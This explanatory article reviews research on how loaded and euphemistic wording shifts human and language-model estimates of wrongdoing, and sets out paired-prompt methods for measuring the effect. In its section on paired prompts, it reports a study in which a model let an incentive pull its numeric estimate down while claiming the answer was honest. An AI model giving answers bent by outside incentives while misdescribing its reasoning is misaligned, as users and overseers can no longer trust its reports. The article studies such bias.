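# How morally charged and emotive wording affects language models' estimates of wrongdoing

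## Loaded wording and its effect on human judges

Large language models increasingly judge human conduct from written accounts. They decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and they can sort complaints or search a company's records for signs of fraud. Many ordinary words for what people do imply a judgment as well as describing the act. Psychologists have long studied how such words affect human readers, and researchers have more recently begun to ask whether they also change a model's judgment when the facts stay the same.

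Suppose a firm's new brake fails a safety test, and the manager in charge leaves the test out of a report to the regulator. One colleague writes that the manager "did not disclose" the failed test, and another writes that the manager "covered up" the test. Both describe the same omission, but "covered up" condemns the manager much more strongly than "did not disclose". "Covered up" is an example of loaded wording, which conveys a moral judgment or a strong feeling along with a description.

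Loaded wording can make an act sound milder as well as harsher. A euphemism is a softer substitute for a plain description, and a dysphemism is a harsher one. *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news report that calls a "wounded civilian" "collateral damage". If the manager's lawyer wrote that the report "focused on the successful tests", that would be a euphemism for the omission. Whether a word is soft or harsh depends on what it replaces. In the study's materials, "to conceal" is a softer substitute for "to lie", but it would be a harsher substitute for "did not disclose".

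"Covered up" may also give the reader new information, that the manager meant to hide the result, in which case a reader who reacts to the phrase may not be making a mistake. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how wording affects thought, describes framing effects in general as "a sensible response to messages that communicate different information".

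### Three kinds of answer

A person or a model that reads about the manager can give three kinds of answer. An estimate of wrongdoing is a probability that misconduct occurred, such as a 40% chance that the manager left the test out on purpose. It can be accurate or inaccurate because there is a fact about what happened, even if nobody ever learns it. A rating of wrongness expresses how bad the act was, for instance on a scale from 0 to 5, and no such fact settles whether 3 or 4 is correct. A verdict reduces the judge's view to a category such as "guilty", "at fault" or "wrong".

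Wording can change a reader's estimate of whether an act was deliberate, their rating of how bad it was, or their verdict, without changing the others. A reader who already knows that the manager left the test out deliberately may still rate the act as worse after reading "covered up". Another reader may go from 40% to 60% sure that the omission was deliberate without changing their view of how bad a deliberate omission is. A verdict is coarser than an estimate because it changes only when the estimate crosses a threshold. If a judge calls anything above 50% misconduct, a rise from 48% to 52% reverses the verdict, but a rise from 52% to 70% doesn't change it.

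Readers' judgments of intent also affect their judgments of wrongness, which makes some experiments hard to interpret. Suppose a reader would rate a deliberate omission 5 for wrongness and a careless one 2, but does not know which it was. If the reader averages over the two possibilities, a 40% chance of intent yields a rating of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2. At 60%, the rating is 3.8, an increase of 0.6 that comes only from a changed view of the facts. A researcher who collects only wrongness ratings cannot tell whether readers changed their view of the facts or judged the same facts more harshly.

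### How a language model gives a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to write a number from 0 to 100. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked 15 model set-ups how likely a statement was before and after one new piece of evidence. Written numbers tend to cluster at the two ends of the scale. When Jhang had the models write five candidate numbers with a weight on each, the share of answers at the extremes fell by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, the number moved 2.0 to 8.9 points further when the prompt introduced the evidence as something learned than when it introduced the same sentence with "someone said".

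A researcher can also get an estimate without having the model write a number. A model produces text in tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher can ask "Did misconduct occur? Answer yes or no" and read off the probabilities of the two answer words. If "yes" has 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the estimate is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), this works only when the answer fits into a single token, and it can go wrong if the model opens with a preliminary remark. The remaining method is to send the same question many times and count the answers, so 75 answers of "yes" in 100 give an estimate of 75%. Token probabilities may approximate that share well. They differ from the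 probability of a whole sentence as a piece of text, which penalises long sentences, according to *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025).

These methods can disagree. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared two of them on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using questions about flight destinations. When asked repeatedly for a single answer, the model named a narrow set of places, but the probabilities it wrote down covered many. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) found closer agreement between written and token probabilities on hard science questions, with similar trends but a systematic offset. Measuring how "covered up" changes a model's estimate therefore requires using the same method for both versions of the story.

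Platforms and firms hand judgments to models partly because they receive more text than their staff can read. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce the content rules of its apps, citing greater accuracy against scams and illegal content as one reason. The new tools use large language models and take over work from outside contractors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of the company's content review by June, and that Meta planned to raise this above 90% for some formats by the end of the year. Meta employees have complained that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up, while Meta says the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans in its tests (Harrison Dupré,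 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Nearly three-quarters of European business leaders report more complaints, grievances or legal claims that employees prepared with AI, according to *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026). An employer with more complaints than its investigators can read has an obvious reason to let a model sort them first. A model working as an agent inside a company may also come across an account of the manager's omission while reading mail and test records for another task, without anyone having asked it for a judgment.

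### Experiments on people

Most of the experiments on human readers collected moral judgments. None of the experiments below asked readers for the probability that misconduct had occurred, though one famous pair did ask about facts.

Stanley and Neck (2025), in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, studied reactions to bribery and fraud in a series of experiments with 3,081 participants. Participants given a euphemistic label for the act judged it less severe than those given a plain one and, as a result, were less inclined to punish the person responsible. Stanley and Neck then tried to undo the effect by openly translating the euphemism into plain words, which reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Both measures were moral judgments, and the experiments did not measure whether participants thought the bribe had been paid.

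A study by Gorodnicheva and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the effect of wording and the effect of changing what someone did, though it had only 38 participants. The researchers wrote 40 short scenes, each in a plain version, a euphemistic version and a harmless version in which nobody broke a norm. In one scene, a doctor asks a blood donor about their HIV status. The donor decides to "conceal" it in the euphemistic version and to talk about it in the harmless one. On a severity scale from 0 to 5, participants rated the plain versions 4.09 on average, the euphemistic ones 3.61 and the harmless ones 0.74. Euphemism therefore lowered the average rating by 0.48 points, about a seventh of the 3.35-point difference between the plain and harmless versions.

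Every participant read all three versions of every scene, so the softening appeared even in people who also read the blunt word for the same act. Enjoying effortful thinking did not seem to protect people either, since questionnaire scores for it had no significant relation to the size of the effect. However, "lie" and "conceal" do not describe quite the same act, since a person can conceal something by keeping silent, and some of the 0.48 may reflect that.

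In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) tested how agreeable and disagreeable terms for an action affect people's judgments of it, in four studies with 1,906 US residents in total. Participants read, for example, that Emily works at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse", and rated how far they agreed with the action. They agreed with it more when the term was more agreeable. In two of the studies they also rated how true the statement was and whether it was strictly speaking a lie, and they judged both kinds of description largely truthful. A speaker can therefore change how people judge an act without giving them much reason to doubt the description.

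*Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports that some participants in the last of the four studies also received factual details of the event. The details weakened the effect of the wording but did not remove it. Readers may fill the gaps in a thin account with whatever the word suggests, and so arrive at different facts, much as in the calculation that led from 3.2 to 3.8 above. That would explain why the details weakened the effect, but not why some of it remained. Walker and colleagues cannot say how much of the effect comes from readers assuming different facts, because they collected evaluations but no estimates of what had happened.

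*The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) used a money game that left participants much less room to fill in missing facts from the wording. One participant decided alone whether to keep all of a 50-cent sum or let another participant have all of it. The instructions stated who would get what under each choice, and differed between groups in a single word: "steal", "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost". Only the 567 people who correctly answered two questions about the payoffs could continue. Overall, 14.1% gave up the money. The rate was 29.5% when keeping the money was described as "steal from the other participant", and 5.0% when giving it up was described as "boost the other participant". The rate for "steal" differed significantly from the rate for every other word, including "take", but the rates for "take" and "give" did not differ significantly from each other.

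Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 new participants to rate each option under each word, from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". The wider the gap between the ratings of the generous and the selfish option, the more people had given up the money under that word. With ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, each extra 0.1 in the gap was associated with about 25% higher odds of giving. Both the participants who chose with real money and those who rated the options knew the payoffs, but the words may still have suggested something beyond the payoffs. Capraro and Vanzo leave open the possibility that the words affect people's sense of who owns the money, and "steal" does imply that it belonged to the other person.

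Harsher wording does not always change people's answers. *Pork Or Pig?*, by Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, describes two studies that asked some people about "beef" and "pork" and others about "cow" and "pig". The blunter words made no significant difference to how many people said they had eaten the meat, or to their agreement with a statement about animal welfare. This may be because people already know which animals the meat comes from.

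Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer's 1974 experiments asked about facts. According to Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer*, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents and estimated how fast the cars were going. Each student was asked a question that used one of five verbs for the crash: "smashed", "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted".

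A higher speed estimate might mean only that the verb had influenced a guess. So Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the other 50 nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group reported seeing some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. Because there was no glass, these reports were errors, whereas a shift in a wrongness rating never shows by itself that a judge has made an error.

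Loftus and Palmer concluded that the verb had changed the students' memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza disputed this kind of conclusion in 1985. They showed people slides of a theft that included a hammer, then gave some of them a text that called it a wrench. When asked to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, 66% of the misled participants and 69% of the others chose the hammer, so the original memory seemed to be intact. This dispute matters little for the effect of wording on answers, because the wording changes the answer whether or not it changes the memory.

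The limits on this effect matter more. Simply Psychology also describes a 1986 study in which Yuille and Cutshall interviewed 13 witnesses to a real armed robbery in Vancouver and found that two misleading questions had virtually no influence on them. In another experiment, Loftus gave participants a text that called a red purse brown, and 98% still remembered it as red. People resisted suggestions about things they had seen clearly, just as the participants of Walker and colleagues reacted less to a word when they had the details. A language model that reads one line about the manager's report has no memory of the event to check it against. If models resemble people in this respect, loaded wording should affect them most when the account is short.

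## When a loaded word counts as evidence

A wording shift is the change in a judge's answer when a loaded word replaces a neutral one. The shift is a mistake only if both versions give the judge the same information. A manager who "did not disclose" a failed test may simply have forgotten about it, so "covered up" adds the information that the manager wanted to hide it.

The same distinction matters in law. Chest of Books' *Other Instances Where Silence May Be Fraudulent*, part of a treatise on contracts, quotes a ruling that "mere silence is quite different from concealment". In 1938 a savings bank sold a house in Massachusetts to a buyer who found termites in it two years later. The buyer sued, alleging that the bank had known about the termites and "falsely and fraudulently concealed" them. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, Qua (1942) gave the state supreme court's decision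 for the bank. The buyer had not alleged that the bank made a false statement or tried to stop anyone from finding the termites. Qua therefore read "concealed" as "mere failure to reveal", and held that calling it fraudulent added nothing without further facts.

At that stage the court took the alleged facts as true and decided only whether they made the bank liable, without estimating a probability. But the case shows that a writer can say "concealed" about someone who only kept silent, so a reader can't treat the word as proof of an active effort to hide something.

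### Four kinds of wording

Loaded accounts differ in how much they add to a neutral one. The table compares four additions to the sentence "The manager left the failed test out of the report" and shows what change each would justify in a judge's estimate of how likely it is that the omission was deliberate.

| Kind of wording | Example | Reasonable change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Added fact | "left the failed test out to mislead the regulator" | Large, if the writer could know the manager's purpose |
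| Thick verb | "covered up the failed test" | Moderate, depending on how carefully the writer uses the verb |
| Pure evaluation | "shamefully left the failed test out" | Little or none |
| Unrelated feeling | The neutral sentence, after a paragraph about the writer's grief for a dead parent | None |

The phrase "to mislead the regulator" adds a claim about the manager's purpose that is not in the neutral sentence. An engineer who heard the manager discuss the report could know whether that claim is true, while a stranger would be guessing.

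Writers can also add a fact without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes how speakers mark some information as taken for granted. A class handout by the linguist Potts gives the example "Why did you murder Prof. Jones?", which asks about reasons and presupposes the murder. Similarly, "Why did the manager cover up the test?" presupposes the cover-up. Listeners often go along with such presuppositions, and linguists call this accommodation. Clauses of time can carry presuppositions too. When Loftus and Palmer asked how fast the cars were going "when they smashed into each other", they presupposed the smash. A presupposed fact deserves no more weight than the same speaker's plain assertion of it, and it is easier to overlook.

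"Covered up" is a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1985 that the use of such concepts is both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". "Selfish", for example, is a criticism, but it applies only if the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. Thin terms such as "wrong" and "bad" condemn an act but barely describe it. The descriptive part of "covered up" is the intention to hide, which can justify a higher estimate.

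Philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning or only of how people use it. "Cruel and not bad in any way" sounds contradictory, which suggests that badness is part of what "cruel" means. Evidence for the other view comes from people who see nothing praiseworthy in sexual restraint. They avoid calling anyone "chaste", but they also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither sentence claims that she is. The praise seems to remain even when a sentence denies or questions the claim, as a presupposition would.

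Someone judging the manager's conduct doesn't need to settle that dispute, but the examples show why the grammar around a loaded word matters. The question "Did the manager cover up the test?" conveys disapproval of cover-ups without claiming that there was one. It should change an estimate of wrongdoing much less than the statement "The manager covered up the test", though it may still be a sign that somebody is suspicious.

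"Shamefully" adds no event or motive, so deleting it removes no claim about the manager's conduct. A reader might still raise the estimate slightly, on the theory that a writer this angry knows something more. According to Fallacy Files' *Loaded Words*, Jeremy Bentham called words that assume a judgment instead of proving it "question-begging epithets". The page recommends replacing such words with neutral ones to see what remains, and tries this on a newspaper column by William Safire. Safire wrote that the US Supreme Court had "flinched" from stopping the jailing of two journalists, and the neutral version uses "refused". As the page points out, "flinched" suggests that the court acted out of fear. "Refused" omits that claim, so "flinched" is closer to a thick verb than "shamefully" is, and a researcher who writes neutral versions has to check for such losses.

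Grief for a parent who died of unrelated causes is incidental emotion, meaning emotional material with no bearing on the case. It is as likely to precede a false accusation as a true one, so it should not change the estimate. If the parent died because the new brake failed, the grief is evidence of how much harm followed, which could affect a rating of wrongness, but not of whether the manager left the test out on purpose.

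### The choice of word as testimony

A writer's choice of "covered up" is evidence that an omission was deliberate if writers use the phrase more often for deliberate omissions than for innocent ones. Suppose 10% of omissions are deliberate, and writers say "covered up" in 30% of the deliberate cases and 10% of the innocent ones. Of 1,000 accounts, 100 concern deliberate omissions, and 30 of these contain the phrase. The other 900 concern innocent omissions, and 90 of these contain it. So 30 of the 120 accounts with "covered up" concern deliberate omissions, and a judge who reads the phrase should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%.

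Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. The likelihood ratio is the rate of the phrase in deliberate cases divided by its rate in innocent ones, here 30% / 10% = 3. The rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

(10 / 90) × 3 = 1/3, which is a probability of 25%.

The milder phrase is evidence too. If all the other writers say "did not disclose", 70 of those 880 accounts concern deliberate omissions, or about 8%. A perfectly calibrated judge would therefore answer 25% for the loaded version of the story and 8% for the milder one, so wording can shift an estimate by 17 percentage points without any error.

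Suppose a coin toss decided which phrase the writer used, and the judge knows it. "Covered up" then appears in half of the deliberate cases and half of the innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10%. Researchers who study wording similarly assign the words without regard to what happened. The model, however, usually sees only what looks like an ordinary complaint. If it thought an ordinary writer and a coin toss were equally likely, the phrase would have a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.30, and the right answer would be about 13%. A shift in such an experiment therefore shows that the word had an effect, but it shows an error only if the model had reason to know that the word carried no information.

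The 30% and 10% are invented, but people's choice of words does depend on circumstances in this way. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which participants rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had a die with five black sides and one white side. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of those with one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36% of those with five. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, so a listener who initially thought the two dice equally likely could become 70% sure, on hearing the number of black results, that the speaker's die had one black side.

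Inferences of this kind can produce a wording effect by themselves. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) showed this with 414 students in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*. Some students read that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" and rated his value at 4.93 on a scale from 0 to 10. Others read that he "missed 60%" and rated it at 3.42. Another group read one of the same sentences and instead estimated how often a typical player scores. Their estimates averaged 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed". Leong and colleagues then passed each estimate to a new student, who read that the player had made 40% and missed 60%. The new students' ratings averaged 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". They all read the same description of the player, so the difference came from the earlier students'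 inferences.

### Counting the same facts twice

The likelihood ratio of 3 applies to a judge who has only the account. Suppose the judge has also read an email in which the manager asks an engineer to keep the failed test out of the report. If such emails are six times as common in deliberate cases as in other cases, the estimate rises from 10% to 40%. The writer of the account saw the same email and wrote "covered up" because of it. A judge who also multiplies the odds by 3 for that phrase reaches 67% by counting the email twice. The estimate should stay at 40% unless the writer knew something else that the judge does not.

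Several accounts can also repeat one piece of evidence. Five independent complaints with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise a 10% estimate above 96%. If four of the writers copied the phrase from the fifth, the estimate should rise only to 25%. Qua's objection to the buyer's adverbs is similar, since the court already had the alleged facts behind "fraudulently" and gave the word no weight of its own.

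People who know the relevant facts seem to rely less on wording. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues gave 364 people a quiz about professional basketball and asked them to rate a player who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of free throws. In their statistical model, ratings differed between the two wordings by 2.27 points for people with no correct answers and 0.56 for those with a perfect score. For a medical treatment, where basketball knowledge doesn't help, the difference stayed near 2.4 points at every level of knowledge. However, the first experiment found no effect of self-reported knowledge, and an unplanned analysis of the second found the pattern only among women, because men did not react to the wording.

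Language models may be worse at this. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) had each model choose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as either lives saved or lives lost. Before choosing, the models could open up to four of seven cards with more information. The wording still affected most models' choices after they had this information, and two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between the wordings. The gap narrowed in the other models, but some of that may not reflect better judgment, because most of the added details counted against the gamble and so pushed the models towards the safe option under both wordings.

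If models used wording only to fill gaps in their knowledge, the cards should have helped more. But the cards may not have filled the same gap as the wording, and the study measured choices, not estimates of wrongdoing. It also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Earlier research had found them largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

### Whether a model should respond to wording at all

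In a 1986 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that any theory of rational choice must include description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions lead to identical decisions. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark for language models, applies a similar standard. It counts a change in a model's answer as bias if the question's wording changed but the evidence did not. This is reasonable when the model has all the evidence the user has. For example, if a user attaches the manager's report and asks about "the cover-up", the model should base its answer on the report.

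Sher and McKenzie argue that two descriptions should lead to the same decision only if they are "information equivalent", meaning that the choice between them tells the listener nothing relevant. They object that logical equivalence is not enough. "The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are true in exactly the same situations, but a listener also learns which one the speaker chose. "Covered up" and "did not disclose" are not even logically equivalent, so the argument for responding to them differently is stronger.

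The argument is stronger still for a model that reads two lines about the manager and cannot question the writer. Language models learn from human writing, in which word choice correlates with what happened. In the example above, a model that ignored the wording would answer 10% to every account, although the true rates are 25% for one phrase and 8% for the other. Training it to give identical answers would make it less accurate. *Against extensionality* also defends some framing effects as rational because a frame makes one aspect of a decision salient. "Covered up" might prompt a judge to ask who gained from the omission, a question that the neutral account allows but does not prompt.

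However, an accuser can choose the wording. Suppose a rival wants the manager dismissed, and would write "covered up" in 95% of deliberate cases and 90% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so the phrase should raise the estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. If this rival writes "did not disclose" instead, the estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%, because even someone eager to accuse the manager avoided the stronger phrase. "Covered up" would have a different likelihood ratio if the manager's own lawyer wrote it.

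Speakers choose words to suit their aims. In unpublished experiments that Sher and McKenzie describe, participants read a full account of two programmes against a disease, including how many people would live and how many would die. Those told to argue for the safe programme were more likely to describe the outcomes as lives "saved" than those told to argue for the gamble. In another version, participants were not asked to persuade anyone, but 81% of those who preferred the safe programme still described its outcome as lives "saved", compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. They had all read the same facts, so their wording revealed their preferences and nothing about the programmes. Likewise, an accuser's choice of the words "covered up" may reveal only that they dislike the manager.

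If complaints that say "covered up" get more attention from a model, more accusers will learn to use the phrase in innocent cases, and its likelihood ratio will fall. Complaints written with AI also weaken the signal, because the phrase may come from the writing tool rather than from anything the employee saw.

A sound judge therefore has to consider who is writing. According to *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), trust in a speaker depends on the speaker's competence and motives. People do take motives into account. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific findings less credible once they learned that private money had paid for them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, found that in controlled tests models discounted biased sources much as people do, but that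 they did so far less reliably with real sponsored content. Models may also be too charitable about motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of motives with those of simulated respondents from Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and four Claude models. If the pattern in its title extends to accusers, a model would be slow to suspect that someone wrote "covered up" out of spite.

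A model has the strongest reason to respond to wording when the writer is a stranger with no stake in the outcome and there is no other information. Complaints and accusations often come from people who do have a stake, so it is hard to defend reacting to "covered up" the same way in every case. A researcher can test whether a model takes the source into account by keeping the phrase and changing what the prompt includes about who wrote it or how it was chosen. The estimate of wrongdoing should fall if the prompt identifies the writer as the manager's rival, and "covered up" should have no effect if the prompt explains that a coin toss decided the phrase.

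## Measuring the effect with paired prompts

A paired prompt consists of two versions of an account that state the same facts, one with a charged phrase and one without it. If a model reads that a manager "covered up" a failed test and puts the chance of misconduct at 30%, a researcher cannot tell from that answer alone whether the phrase raised the estimate from 20% or the model would have answered 30% without it. The researcher can find out by giving the same model the version without the phrase.

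Asking a model whether the wording influenced it is a poor substitute for comparing paired prompts. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models in a note that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. In one run, an estimate of 40 million or less would send the money. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it should ignore the note, then lowered its estimate step by step from 54 million to 36 million, insisting along the way that this was its honest answer. One run proves little, because estimates also fall for ordinary reasons. But when Betley and colleagues ran each prompt many times and reversed the rule about the threshold, most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause.

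### Writing the two versions

The researcher first lists the facts that both versions must contain. For the brake manager, these might be that the brake failed a safety test on 3 March, that the manager received the result on 5 March, and that the report sent to the regulator on 20 March does not mention the test. In the neutral version, the manager "did not disclose" the test. The loaded version replaces "did not disclose" with "covered up" and is otherwise identical.

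These two versions still don't give quite the same information, because "covered up" implies that the manager intended to hide something. The researcher can reduce the problem by stating in both versions that the writer has seen only the test record and the report, and so has no private knowledge of the manager's intentions.

Next, someone who has not seen the model's answers checks whether the rewording changed any facts, because researchers can easily miss changes in their own materials. For example, *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) used 52 questions, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative tone, and describes the three versions as having the same content. One neutral question is "Is justice harsher for people from minorities?" The positive version begins "Isn't it obvious that", and the negative version calls the idea "dubious". These two versions also reveal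 what the user believes, so the model's answers may differ because of the user's opinion rather than the tone.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used a stricter check in an audit of consumer complaints that two models had rewritten in different styles. Two other models compared each original with its rewrites without seeing any decision about the complaint. They listed every difference in amounts, dates, responsibility, certainty and other details, and judged whether it could reasonably change the outcome. Priest trusted a checker only if it caught at least 80% of the factual changes deliberately made to test it. One checker found important changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%, even though the rewriting models had been told to preserve every fact. The difference between the two rates also shows that checkers can disagree about what counts as the same facts.

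Adding a paragraph about the writer's grief also makes the prompt longer, so a test of incidental emotion should use a comparison prompt with a paragraph of similar length about something dull. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used this kind of control with models that judge which of two answers is better. Some prompts included a note that the assistant behind one answer belonged to a certain group, such as refugees, while the control note said "software engineer". The identity notes changed no more verdicts than the control did, so the models seem to have reacted to the presence of a note rather than to the group it named.

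### Repeating and varying the question

Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The researcher therefore sends each version several times, and the variation among answers to the same version is the noise floor. Every prompt should start a new conversation, because a model that has seen both versions can make its answers match. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave each AI character a series of dilemmas in one continuous conversation. One character with a sceptical personality remarked on the "lightning round" of scenarios, and later guessed that the test was about whether its advice changed between them.

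The order of the possible answers needs to vary too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) ran each of its two-option dilemmas in both orders and averaged the results. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the answers because their materials came from an earlier benchmark that always listed the better answer first. Without shuffling, a model that tended to pick the first answer would have looked accurate.

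Repeating a single prompt makes a model's estimates look more stable than they are. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models to rate the same actions using many equivalent questions that differed in scale and phrasing. In the typical model set-up, chance variation between repetitions accounted for only 9.8% of the variation between these questions. A model might answer 20% every time it reads "did not disclose" and 24% every time it reads "left out". A researcher who only repeated the first prompt would find no noise and could mistake any small difference for an effect of loaded wording.

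The remedy is to write several equally neutral versions of the account and measure how much the model's estimates vary between them. The instructions given with the account need the same check. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judge models with a pair of instructions that meant the same thing, on ten questions with 20 trials each. Switching the instructions reversed the majority verdict on several questions.

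The last part of the design is a positive control, a change in the facts that should move the answer. Researchers can compare the shift it causes with the shift caused by wording. The control also helps them avoid being misled by a null result, since a model whose answers barely depend on the account will not react to loaded wording either. Priest's positive controls added a documented error by the bank, turned the problem into the customer's own mistake, or multiplied every dollar amount by ten, while keeping the wording and tone. For the brake manager, one control could add an email in which the manager tells an engineer to hide the test from the regulator, which should raise the estimate. Another could add a record showing that the manager attached the test result but the regulator's website rejected the file, which should lower it.

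### Measuring a change in an estimate

Percentage points are an awkward measure of how far an estimate moved. A rise from 50% to 60% is a modest change of mind, but a rise from 1% to 11% means that the model now considers misconduct eleven times as likely. Log-odds take account of this. If the model's estimate is p₀ with neutral wording and p₁ with loaded wording, then

wording shift = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

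The rise from 50% to 60% is a shift of 0.41, while the rise from 1% to 11% is a shift of 2.50. The table applies the formula to invented estimates for the brake manager.

| Version | Estimate of wrongdoing | Shift from the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| "did not disclose the failed test" | 20% | |
| "left the failed test out" | 22% | 0.12 |
| "covered up the failed test" | 30% | 0.54 |
| "did not disclose the failed test", plus the email that proves intent | 80% | 2.77 |

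The loaded phrase moves the estimate more than four times as far as the neutral paraphrase, so ordinary sensitivity to phrasing is unlikely to explain the whole shift. The loaded phrase changes only one verb, yet it moves the estimate about a fifth as far as the email, which proves intent.

By Bayes' rule, a shift of 0.54 would be justified by a likelihood ratio of e^0.54, or about 1.71. The calibrated judge described earlier, who had only the writer's word to go on, answered 25% to "covered up" and 8% to "did not disclose". That shift is about 1.35, which is larger than 0.54, yet the judge made no error.

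Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and models often give estimates at these extremes. Researchers therefore have to choose limits in advance, such as counting 0% as 1% and 100% as 99%. The choice of limits can change the average shift considerably, so researchers should publish it with the results.

### Counting changed verdicts

If the model answers "misconduct" or "no misconduct", there may be no estimate to compare. The researcher can instead count flips, the cases in which the verdict changes between the two versions. Some of them would have happened anyway. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this with two rates. The consistency rate CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the researcher sends the identical prompt again, and the robustness rate RR is the share that stay the same after the rewording. The excess of flips over the noise floor is

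E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

If repetition changes 6% of the verdicts and loaded wording changes 15%, then E = 0.94 − 0.85 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Subtracting the chance flips gives a conservative estimate of the wording's effect. Suppose the loaded wording alone would flip 20 verdicts in 100, and chance alone would flip 10 in 100. Chance will flip about 2 of the 20 back, leaving 18 changed, and will flip about 8 of the other 80. The researcher sees 18 + 8 = 26 changed verdicts, subtracts 10 and gets 16 instead of 20.

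If the model chooses between two verdicts, the wording alone flips a share q of its verdicts, and chance acts independently of the wording, then the excess E equals q(2CR − 1). An excess of 9 points with a CR of 0.94 implies that q is 0.09 / 0.88, or about 10%. Lukassen and colleagues show that E cannot exceed q even if chance and the wording tend to affect the same cases. They assume that chance flips verdicts on reworded prompts as often as on repeated ones, which might not hold if loaded wording makes the model less certain.

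The excess E doesn't measure the direction of the flips. It would be the same whether loaded wording turned ten innocent verdicts into guilty ones or turned five each way. Direction is essential to a question about wrongdoing, so the researcher should count flips towards and away from misconduct separately.

A small experiment can also produce an excess of 9 points by luck. With 100 cases, and assuming the two flip rates are independent, the 95% interval around it runs from roughly 1 to 17 points. With 500 cases, it runs from about 5 to 13. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the lower end of the interval is above 5 points, which the example would barely meet with 500 cases. Sending the same few cases more often is no substitute for adding new ones. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but calculated the uncertainty of each result from at most 18 dilemmas, because more answers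 about one dilemma are little evidence of how a model treats others.

### How a yes-or-no question can mislead

The question at the end of the prompt can also distort the answer. If the prompt ends with "Did the manager commit misconduct? Answer yes or no", a "yes" could reflect a finding of fault, a bias toward the word "yes", or a bias toward the first option listed.

Huang designed a way to separate them, using 20 moral dilemmas such as sacrificing one person for others, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one course of action broke a moral rule for the greater good. Models had to say whether they approved of this action and, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. The two prompts differed only in the verb, so a model with a settled view should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Huang tested ten models in 23 set-ups. The experiment measured moral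 approval, not estimates of wrongdoing.

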